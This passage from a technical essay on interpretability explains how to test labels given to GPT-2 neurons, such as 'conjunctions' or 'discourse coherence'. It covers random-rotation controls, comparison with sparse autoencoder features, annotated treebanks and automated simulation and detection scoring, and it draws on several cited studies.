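De Varda and colleagues also found an advantage for the original axes when they compared models with each other. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. The advantage was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, so most of it seems to be learned.

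De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best rotation. One rotation per layer, shared by all the features, gave average correlations of 0.58 to 0.78, far above those of the original axes. The models therefore hold a lot of information about these features in single directions, but mostly in directions that don't line up with a coordinate. This is why they call the axes "partially canonical".

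The gaps are consistent enough to show that the effect is real, but too small for a researcher to conclude much about any one coordinate. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance and one of 0.25 for about 6%, so a researcher who finds a coordinate that matches a feature should expect to find a random direction that matches it nearly as well. Single coordinates are worth studying, but a match needs to be compared with random directions before it can support a label. Even a coordinate that matches a feature clearly better than random directions do can respond to several unrelated things, as de Varda and colleagues point out.

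These numbers can't be carried over directly to Balogh's neurons, because none of the features is a part-of-speech tag and hidden states have no GELU to favour their coordinate axes. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when searching for MLP neurons that recur in retrained models. A neuron passed only if its correlation with its closest matches in the other copies exceeded its correlation with the closest matches among random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5. Only a few neurons passed, but those few are far from arbitrary.

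To test whether N2 is such a case, a researcher could randomly rotate the 3,072 activations of layer 11, perhaps 100 times, and compute AUROC for conjunctions on every new axis. Each axis is a mixture of neurons, so a firing threshold of 0.1 would be meaningless, and AUROC doesn't need one. The sign of a mixture is also arbitrary, so the researcher should subtract values below 0.5 from 1. If many mixtures separate conjunctions from other words as well as N2 does, the layer contains information about conjunctions, but there is no reason to attach the label to N2 in particular.

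## Checking a label against sparse autoencoder features

A random mixture of neurons can show whether a label is specific to one neuron, but it has no meaning of its own, so it can't show what else the neuron responds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns mixtures that account for a layer's activations using only a few mixtures at a time. Comparing N2 with these mixtures can show whether its activity has one source or several. The comparison also works for labels such as "discourse coherence" that match no part-of-speech tag.

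In the April preprint, Balogh argues that his 27 named neurons are legible without an SAE, and that SAEs would be most useful for the roughly 3,040 neurons he left unnamed. But it is still unclear whether N2 has a single meaning, and SAE features are one way to test that.

### How an SAE is trained

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder takes the list of activations x at one token and calculates the amount of each feature:

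f = ReLU( W(x − b) + c )

W is a grid of weights with one row per feature, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from these amounts:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of this loss over billions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

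The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Every direction d has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions, without making the amounts sparser.

The penalty also removes weak activity. Suppose one feature fits a token perfectly at an activation of 3, and λ is 0.5. The loss is then (3 − f)² + 0.5f, which is lowest at f = 2.75. If the perfect activation were below 0.25, the loss would be lowest at f = 0. Some of a neuron's weak activity may therefore have no matching feature.

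Many newer SAEs use Top-K instead, which keeps the k highest feature scores at each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A Top-K feature can have a positive score and still be inactive because k other features scored higher (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*).

Neither kind of training uses the features' names or their effects on the model's output, so the names and the effects can each serve as a separate check on what a feature does.

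### Three ways to compare a neuron with features

The available comparisons depend on which activations the SAE reads. If it reads the 3,072 activations of the MLP, each feature's direction contains one weight for every neuron, and the decoder's formula for N2 alone is:

a(N2) ≈ b(N2) + f₁d₁(N2) + f₂d₂(N2) + …

The researcher can calculate how much each feature contributes to N2's activation at any token, then average the contributions over a corpus. The average matters more than the weight, since a feature with a large weight on N2 contributes little overall if it is rarely active. The squares of a feature's weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.9 means that N2 makes up 81% of the feature. If a feature were spread evenly over the layer, each weight would be 0.018. According to *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a researcher can still reason about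 a feature that combines fewer than ten neurons, but not one that draws on a large part of the layer.

Many public SAEs take the hidden state as input instead. If an SAE uses the hidden state after layer 11, the researcher can test a label about N2's effect by computing the cosine similarity between N2's 768 output weights and each feature's direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04, and the best match among 24,576 random directions would be about 0.15, so a best match below that is no better than chance.

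This comparison could not separate most of Balogh's labels, because six of his seven neurons have similar output weights. If every pair of the six had a cosine of 0.6, which is within the range he reports, a feature pointing along their average would have a cosine of 0.82 with each and would seem to match six different labels. It would probably also match N2123, the exception neuron. Balogh reports a cosine of 0.84 between N2123 and the average of the consensus neurons, although N2123 is strongly active mainly where few of them fire.

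The remaining comparison uses activations and works with any SAE. The researcher runs the model over held-out text, records N2 and all the features at every token, and correlates them. Since N2 may depend on several features at once, a sparse regression is more informative:

a(N2) ≈ c + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + …

A penalty on the size of the βs sets most of them to zero. The researcher fits the regression on part of the text and measures how much of N2's variance it explains on the rest. If the SAE takes the MLP's activations as input, a good fit is expected, because N2 is one of the activations the SAE was trained to reconstruct. The number of features the fit needs, compared with other neurons in the layer, is more informative.

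| Result | What it means for the label |
|---|---|
| One feature follows the neuron closely | The neuron probably has one main role, but the label still has to fit that feature's activations |
| Several features respond to related things | The label may be right, or it may describe only part of a broader role |
| Several features respond to unrelated things | The neuron is polysemantic, and the label covers only part of its activity |
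| Many features contribute a little each | The neuron has no clear role of its own, so any short label will be inaccurate |
| One feature matches the output weights but not the activations | The match supports a label about effect, not one about response |
| No features fit well | The result is inconclusive, because the SAE may have missed what the neuron responds to |

### Neurons that split into several features

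*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives two extreme examples, a neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated short sequences of words. A good SAE might have one feature that matches the French neuron, but it would probably need about six to account for the other.

Most cases are less clear. A conjunction neuron might match separate features for "and" between nouns, "and" between clauses, and "but". This would not refute the label "conjunctions", since larger SAEs tend to divide broad concepts into narrower features, which is called feature splitting. To test the label, the researcher checks whether the features together cover the conjunctions and leave out other words. If one of the features is active on commas, the label needs to change.

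Splitting also lowers the individual correlations. Suppose a neuron fires on 9% of tokens, and a set of equally common features divides those tokens without overlap. If the neuron and features are treated as either on or off, the neuron's correlation with each feature is 0.56 with three features and 0.30 with ten. In both cases, the features together predict the neuron perfectly.

The calculation helps interpret a figure that researchers use to argue that features are not just neurons. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that 82% of the features it examined had a correlation of at most 0.3 with any neuron. One commenter accepts this as evidence for SAEs but points out that the other 18% correlate more strongly. The 82% could also still be closely related to neurons, because a neuron made up of ten such features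 would have a correlation of 0.3 with each of them.

A sum of features can miss a concept that requires several features to be active together. In artificial two-dimensional data, Zhang and colleagues looked for a group of points surrounded by other groups. Each ReLU feature is active on one side of a straight line, so no single feature could enclose the group. The best one had an F1 score of 0.41. Requiring seven features to be active at once raised the score to 0.89. If a regression on N2 fits poorly, the researcher should also try combinations of its most closely related features.

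### Neurons that are almost always active

A neuron like N2, which fires on 88.4% of tokens, is a poor match for features designed to be sparse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the most reproducible features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. N2's on-off correlation with a feature that rare could be at most 0.024, even if N2 fired every time the feature was active.

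The SAE's constant b can hide much of N2's activity too. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.8 on 88% of tokens and 0 on the other 12%. If a feature supplied the 0.8, its average amount would be 0.70 per token. If the constant supplied 0.8 everywhere and a feature subtracted it on the 12%, the feature's average amount would be only 0.10, so the sparsity penalty would be lower. N2's best match may therefore be a feature with a negative weight that is active when N2 is silent, and a search for positive matches would miss it. Such a feature would be useful for checking the label "clausal continuation", since Balogh describes N2 as silent at clause boundaries.

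Some SAE features are active far more often than the rest. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. To test whether SAE training had created these dense features, they removed the directions the features occupy from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and the new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model.

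Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's feature activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that varies above and below an average. N2 could match such a pair, with one feature active when N2's activation is above its average and the other when it is below. Correlating N2's activation with the difference between the two features' activations would reveal this.

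Some of the dense features follow part of speech, as a grammatical label for N2 would predict. Others follow a token's position in a sentence or paragraph. One pair late in the model closely follows entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, and features near the end of the model are generally more closely related to its output. Balogh's seven neurons are in GPT-2's last layer and fire together more often when the next token is easy to predict, so a match with an entropy feature would be at least as plausible as a match with a grammatical one.

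### When two names agree

Reading the names of SAE features is quicker than comparing activations, but much less reliable. Neuronpedia lists feature 22862 of an SAE with 24,576 features, applied to GPT-2 Small's hidden state just before layer 8. GPT-4o-mini named this feature "linguistic elements related to verbs and their tenses" based on a list of tokens and their activations. A researcher who had labelled a neuron "verb tense" might take that name as confirmation.

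Judging by the rest of the page, the feature seems to be about discussions of grammar, such as a passage explaining the past tense, rather than verbs in the past tense. The tokens whose scores it raises most include "pronouns", "noun", "verb", "suffix" and "tense". It is also active on only 0.057% of tokens. Verbs make up about 10% of English words, so even if it were active only on verbs, it would miss more than 99% of them.

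Names can also agree because the same method produced them. If a language model names both the neuron and the feature from their top-activating tokens, any bias in the method affects both names. For example, two mixed units could both be named for verbs because each has a few verbs among its top tokens. Names can also match by chance, because the SAE has thousands of features. If one name in a thousand sounded like "verb tense", this SAE would have about 25 such features, and finding one would be no evidence for the neuron's label.

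Comparing activations avoids this problem because it doesn't use the names. In 512,000 tokens, the Neuronpedia feature would be active on about 290. A neuron that fires on 10% of tokens would fire about 51,000 times, so the feature could account for at most 0.6% of the neuron's firings, however similar their names are.

The page also has a table of "correlated neurons", which could mislead someone looking for MLP neurons. This SAE takes the hidden state as input, so the neuron numbers in the table refer to the 768 dimensions of that state. The feature's highest correlation with any of these dimensions is 0.12.

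### Part-of-speech features in Llama 3

The most detailed evidence on how SAE features match grammatical categories comes from Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They ran Llama-3-8B on GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens from genres such as news, blogs and academic writing. Their SAE has 131,072 features and takes as input the hidden state after layer 30, near the end of the model.

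When the model split a word into pieces, they used the first piece because they thought averaging over the pieces might dilute the signal. This choice probably causes more problems for nouns and verbs than for short words like "and".

For each of the 17 universal tags, Bondielli and colleagues trained a probe to separate words with that tag from all others. They ranked the features by how strongly they counted toward the tag, then took features from the top of the list until 95% of the tag's words activated at least one of them. This took 4 features for coordinating conjunctions, 16 for prepositions, 34 for nouns and 81 for adjectives. The 17 groups together contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one group.

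Bondielli and colleagues caution that a small set of unchanging words needs only a few features, each of which could respond to one word. "And", "but" and "or" make up most of the conjunction tag, so four features could cover it without any of them representing conjunctions in general. The small number of features therefore doesn't show that the model has a compact category for conjunctions.

On held-out text, most groups were still active on at least 95% of the words they were meant to cover. They were also active on many other words. To measure this, Bondielli and colleagues calculated a distinctiveness score for each tag:

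D = share of the tag's words that activate its own group ÷ sum of the shares that activate each of the 17 groups

D would be 1 if the tag's words activated only their own group, and 0.06 if they activated all the groups equally often. The average was 0.27. Coordinating conjunctions scored 0.26, which means a typical conjunction activated its own group and two or three others.

The groups did worse on short sentences written for the study, such as "I see the dog" and "I walk". When every active group counted as a predicted tag, average recall was 0.94 but precision was 0.19, or about four wrong predictions for each right one. Precision was low partly because some features respond to the first token of a text. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentences, activity that had seemed to belong to the pronoun "I" moved to the number.

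They also trained probes to choose among all the tags at once, with several comparisons:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features, with a random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The 34-point gap in accuracy between real and random tags is good evidence that the probe does more than memorise words. But the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model processes any context, did as well as the SAE features. Much of the tag information is therefore available from the words alone, and these scores don't show that the features use context. The groups for nouns and verbs also overlap on words that can be either, such as "drink".

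The activations at layer 30 gave higher accuracy than the SAE features, so an SAE isn't necessary for detecting part of speech. However, the SAE narrows the information down to a subset of its features. A probe using only the 498 selected features reached an accuracy of 0.87 in cross-validation, about the same as a probe using all of them. Replacing the 498 with randomly chosen features reduced accuracy to 0.24.

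Bondielli and colleagues studied one SAE in detail and did not test whether the model uses these features. They repeated parts of the analysis at layers 2 and 15, where the groups contained 530 and 501 features in total. These totals were similar, but the groups changed. Prepositions needed 71 features at layer 2, 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30. The number of features that match a neuron's label may therefore depend on the layer as much as on the label.

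### Why features may be better units than neurons

Bricken and colleagues list three requirements for a useful set of features. People should be able to describe when each feature is active, give a matching description of its effects, and use the features to explain much of what the layer does. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs, often fail the first requirement, but an SAE can give those inputs separate features.

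Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured the difference in Gemma-2-2B. Their "neurons" are positions in the hidden state. For each neuron or SAE feature, they compared the distributions of its activations across concepts, such as four parts of speech. Their separability score for one unit is

score = √( JSD / log₂ k )

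where k is the number of concepts and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the concepts are equally common, the divergence is the number of bits of information that the activation gives about which concept is present. The score is 0 if all the distributions are the same and 1 if none of them overlap. With four tags, an on-off unit that was active on 90% of nouns and 10% of each of the other tags would score 0.45.

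For parts of speech, the average score was 0.34 for positions in the hidden state, 0.54 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. The SAEs also scored higher on the four other datasets. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In the hidden state, about 38% of these units were common to all four, compared with about 18% in the smaller SAE.

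These are substantial improvements, but part of the difference in separability may come from the features being rare. The score is 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept. A feature active only once in the data would therefore get a perfect score, and one active twice would have a one in four chance of a perfect score if the four tags were equally common. Comparing neurons and features with similar firing rates would be fairer. The study also doesn't compare SAE features with MLP neurons.

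### Features that don't match human concepts

Features can be cleaner than neurons and still differ from the concepts people use to name them. First letters are a good test of this because checking whether a word starts with "b" requires no judgment. Zhang and colleagues used 168,964 tokens to examine 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter.

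The feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most features covered more than the letter, and the one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Many favoured tokens with the letter in second place, so "the letter near the start" would describe them better. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. A similarly inexact label could easily pass a test on ordinary text, where the unusual tokens that reveal the error are rare.

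Features can also have gaps because of feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept is inactive on some examples because a more specific feature covers them. The sparsity penalty can cause this by favoring lower total feature activation. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of one unit of a "starts with s" direction and one unit of a "short" direction, at right angles. Using a separate feature for each direction gives a total activation of 2, while a single feature halfway between them can represent the same sum with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Training may therefore produce a "short" feature that includes the "s" direction and leave the general "s" feature inactive on that word.

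The same could happen with conjunctions. If a "but" feature absorbed part of a general conjunction feature, a neuron that fired on every conjunction would match the general feature poorly on "but". This mismatch would come from the SAE, not from an error in the neuron's label. Adding the "but" feature to the regression would show this.

Zhang and colleagues found that a feature that absorbs part of a general concept usually isn't limited to a specific case of that concept. In one SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. Another feature, for the fragment "st", was active on 306 of these, but also on "estanding". Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features didn't start with the letter in question. The two features are therefore better described as overlapping than as parent and child, and a researcher shouldn't assume that the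 features matching a neuron form a neat hierarchy under its label.

### Features that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. If SAE features were the model's true units, these SAEs would be expected to learn the same ones. The features varied more between runs for Top-K SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

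Such percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. Two features usually count as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter rule that requires the encoder weights to match as well. The stricter rule matters for checking labels because the encoder determines when a feature is active, so two features with similar directions could respond to different tokens.

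The number of features in an SAE also matters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE with five seeds and matched 93.3% of its features on average. An SAE that small can describe broad patterns in a model's reasoning, but it would be too coarse to separate a neuron's possible roles.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K SAEs with 16,384 features each on the hidden state at layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

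Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. A match between N2 and a feature for a word fragment would therefore be more likely to disappear with a new seed than a match with a feature for a type of phrase.

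Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another SAE, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this region differently. If N2 depends on the region, its regression may explain a similar share of the variance in each SAE while selecting different features. The overall fit would then be reliable even though the choice of individual features would not be.

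A researcher can repeat the comparison with several SAEs and keep only the matches that recur, or build one SAE from reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, selected those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### SAEs on untrained models

An SAE can also produce readable features from an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then tried to use the descriptions to identify the tokens that activate them. In many cases, the scores for random and trained models were similar. When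 Heap and colleagues replaced the input with noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance.

This is probably because a random network still produces different activations for different words. Features from the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A readable feature for "and" is therefore much weaker evidence that the model has learned something than a feature that activates on conjunctions in one role but not on the same words in another.

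The problem may be smaller for GPT-2 Small than for larger models. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia models, which are close in size to GPT-2 Small. Bricken and colleagues found that similar scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A researcher can test GPT-2 Small by training an SAE on an untrained copy and measuring how closely the neurons in layer 11 match single features. If they match as closely as the trained model's neurons do, a close match for N2 is not evidence that training gave it a particular role.

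## Testing labels that no tagger covers

Comparing a neuron with SAE features doesn't require grammatical tags, but the features also need labels. To test Balogh's label for N1831, "discourse coherence", someone eventually has to read passages and decide whether they fit the label. Those decisions can serve as evidence if the reader follows rules written in advance and can't see the neuron's activations.

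### Turning a label into a rule

Labels are often ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels from OpenAI's 2023 project contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food or just pizza toppings.

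"Discourse coherence" is vaguer than either. Balogh supports it by noting that N1831 fires on phrases that continue a topic, so a testable version might be "the current sentence mentions something that the previous sentence also mentioned". A researcher would then add rules for the doubtful cases:

- A pronoun, a synonym or a shortened name counts as a mention.
- A shared common word such as "the" doesn't count, and neither does a shared broad subject such as history.
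- "However" and "also" don't count by themselves, because writers also use them to introduce something new.
- The judge reads only as far as the marked token, because GPT-2 has read no further at that point.

N1831 fires on 81.0% of tokens, so a random sample would contain few tokens on which it is silent. The researcher could instead draw 200 firing and 200 silent tokens from held-out articles, shuffle them and give them to two judges. Here is an invented result for one judge:

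| | Continues the topic | Doesn't continue it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1831 fires | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| N1831 silent | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Before looking at the neuron, the researcher checks whether the judges agree with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both judges answer "continues" for 65% of tokens, they would agree on 54.5% of tokens by chance. Actual agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of 0.56, which is moderate. A kappa near zero would mean the rule is too unclear to use for testing.

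The sample has far more silent tokens than ordinary text, so the researcher weights the firing row by 0.81 and the silent row by 0.19. After weighting, about 71% of all tokens continue the topic, compared with 75% of those on which N1831 fires. The lift is 1.05 and phi is 0.17. The maximum possible phi at these rates is 0.76, so N1831's high firing rate doesn't explain the low score. The label would have some basis but would account for only about 3% of the variation in firing.

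Even this weak match could instead come from the tokens' positions in their sentences. A writer has had little chance to mention anything again by the second word of a sentence, so "continues" is a more common answer late in a sentence. The researcher should compare tokens at the same distance from the start of their sentences.

### Annotation in place of a judge

Linguists have already made the judgements needed to test some labels. GUM, the English treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used, also marks which expressions refer to the same person or thing. A script could use these marks to apply most of the rule for N1831 to all 252,284 tokens. If N1831 fires as often in GUM as on Wikipedia, the test would include about 48,000 silent tokens instead of 200.

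| Neuron | Label | Annotation that could replace the judge | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1831 | Discourse coherence | Expressions that refer to the same thing | Topics that continue without a repeated mention |
| N2460 | Relational embedding | A dependency parse, which shows the words inside each prepositional phrase | Whether the phrase expresses a relation, as "in the house" does and "in fact" doesn't |
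| N1245 | Argument structure | Semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom | Roles that depend on a noun, as in "her leadership of the party" |

These annotators weren't thinking about any neuron, so they can't have favoured a label. The annotation also makes simple versions of a label easier to reject. "According to" begins a prepositional phrase, but Balogh lists N2460 as firing on it only 3.3% of the time, which already counts against the label "fires in prepositional phrases".

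### Simulation and detection scoring

Most labels have no matching annotation, and people are too slow to judge thousands of neurons. Automatic scoring uses a language model as the judge. The 2023 method from OpenAI, called simulation scoring, correlates a neuron's real activations a with the activations s that GPT-4 predicts from the label, token by token:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

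Here ā and s̄ are the averages. OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise the label using the neuron's activations on them. Larger models also wrote better labels, but even GPT-4's were worse than people's.

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for every token. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested a simpler method for SAE features, called detection:

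1. Divide the feature's activating passages into ten groups by strength and draw five from each.
2. Add 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive.
3. Show a language model the label and five passages at a time, in a random mix, and ask which ones activate the feature.
4. Average the share of activating passages it accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects.

The average in the last step is called balanced accuracy. A judge that accepted every passage would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Detection used a prompt of about 780 tokens to test five passages, and simulation used about 24,000.

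EleutherAI also tried fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and has to determine whether the marks are in the right places. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. However, the judge recognised almost none of the wrongly marked passages. A good detection score may therefore mean only that the judge can recognise the right kind of passage, even if it can't identify which word activates the feature.

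Detection wouldn't work for N1831 without a change. If the neuron fired independently on 81% of tokens, only about one ten-token passage in 16 million would contain no firing. The judge would have to assess single marked tokens instead, as in the test above with 400 tokens.

### How a score can reward a label that is too broad

The choice of test passages can matter more than the choice of judge. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus of 100,000 tokens contains 100 such cases, 60 of them after "don't", and 900 other uses of "stop". A researcher tests three labels on 25 of the feature's top tokens and 25 random ones, then on the whole corpus, treating the feature as on or off:

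| Label | Correlation, top and random tokens | Correlation, whole corpus | Balanced accuracy, whole corpus | F1, whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any "stop" | 1 | 0.31 | 0.995 | 0.18 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

On the small sample, "any 'stop'" gets a perfect score, although the feature is inactive on 90% of the tokens it covers. The error would show up only if one of the 25 random tokens were another "stop", which would happen about 20% of the time. The label that is too narrow scores lower on the small sample but much higher on correlation and F1 over the whole corpus. Balanced accuracy is higher for the broad label even on the whole corpus, because its 900 mistakes are less than 1% of the 99,900 inactive tokens.

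In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such measures for this problem. They took neurons whose correct labels they knew or could identify, and listed the inputs that fitted each label. In the Missing Labels Test, they removed a random half of each list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they added random inputs until each list had doubled in length, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons.

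Five measures passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the intersection over union of the inputs that fire the neuron and those that fit the label. Adding the extra labels lowered correlation for 99.9% of real neurons on a random sample, but for only 60% on a sample that was half top inputs and half random ones. Balanced accuracy and AUROC also failed to penalise broad labels reliably.

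Rare concepts caused most of the failures. In simulations where the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure could detect the extra labels except the share of highly activating inputs that fit the label. Most measures should therefore work for the 19% of tokens where N1831 is silent. But a researcher who reads only N1831's top tokens is relying on the exception, which fails at any firing rate and might give the label "ordinary prose" a perfect score.

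Comparing these papers requires checking how each defines precision and recall. Oikarinen et al. and Huang et al. treat a label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so their "recall" is the share of firings that fit the label. This share is usually called precision when the neuron is treated as a detector. F1 is the same under both conventions.

### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues found that labels with high simulation scores can still have substantial faults. They audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether those strings fitted the label. They checked the data by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed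 the invalid ones.

Neurons sometimes failed to fire on text that matched their labels and sometimes fired on text that didn't. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. So the labels were far better than random ones, but a researcher couldn't safely use one as a description of what a neuron detects.

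Any activation above zero counted as firing, so the neurons may have activated only weakly on some of the strings that didn't fit. The threshold doesn't explain why the neurons didn't fire on 36% of the fitting strings, because their activations there were zero or negative.

Within this group, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. A strong correlation is less likely over a range as narrow as 0.8 to 1, but a label that scored 0.95 was evidently no more reliable than one that scored 0.8. This is partly because OpenAI computed each score from five top excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the five random ones would include it only about 5% of the time.

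Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carry the information described by their labels to the model's answer. In their example about the year after 2023, the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with its value from the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023. If that neuron carries the year, the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using labels that cover about 80,000 neurons. They replaced between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons, starting with those that had the best-scoring labels for the concept. For most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as replacing random neurons, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better than choosing them by label or at random, and the top 20% in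 the first layer accounted for 80% of the effect. They found no task in which replacing a single neuron was enough.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the labels to decide which neurons to edit. But a label that describes a neuron only as responding to years could still be correct, since many neurons could carry the same information together.

### Looking for text that breaks a label

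Random passages rarely show that a label is too broad, so later methods use difficult ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that closely resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. They also write each label as a set of separate components and refine it by searching a tree of revisions. Testing with the similar sentences revealed biases in existing labelling methods, and the new format and search produced better labels.

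For the "stop" feature, similar sentences would include other uses of "stop". If these replaced the 25 random tokens, the balanced accuracy of the label "any 'stop'" would fall from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing. But such a score doesn't measure how often a label fails in ordinary text, where other uses of "stop" make up less than 1% of tokens. A researcher needs random passages to estimate the error rate and similar ones to identify the errors.

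A similar pair for N1831 could keep one sentence and change the sentence before it:

- Engineers finished the bridge in 1932. The bridge carried trams for thirty years.
- Voters elected a new council in 1932. The bridge carried trams for thirty years.

The words "carried trams" and their position in the sentence are the same in both versions, but only the first version continues the topic. If N1831's activation is the same in both versions of many such pairs, the label is probably wrong. A difference would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the change of topic or from the second sentence being less predictable in the second version. Pairs in which the second sentence is about equally predictable in both versions would distinguish these explanations.

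This kind of test matters most for abstract labels. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into other text and used a language model to write counterexamples. A later version of the study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. N1831 could have the same problem if a few connecting words account for most of its match with coherent text.

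A researcher can also compare several labels from the start. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has language models propose several explanations of a feature, design an experiment for each, and revise the explanations based on the results. A label that has outperformed specific alternatives has more support than one that scored well but was never compared with others.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

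A polysemantic neuron needs more than one label, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives it a list of descriptions. One language model writes a broad account of the text that activates the neuron most, and another breaks the account into separate conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and a further model rewrites each group's description over about five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback.

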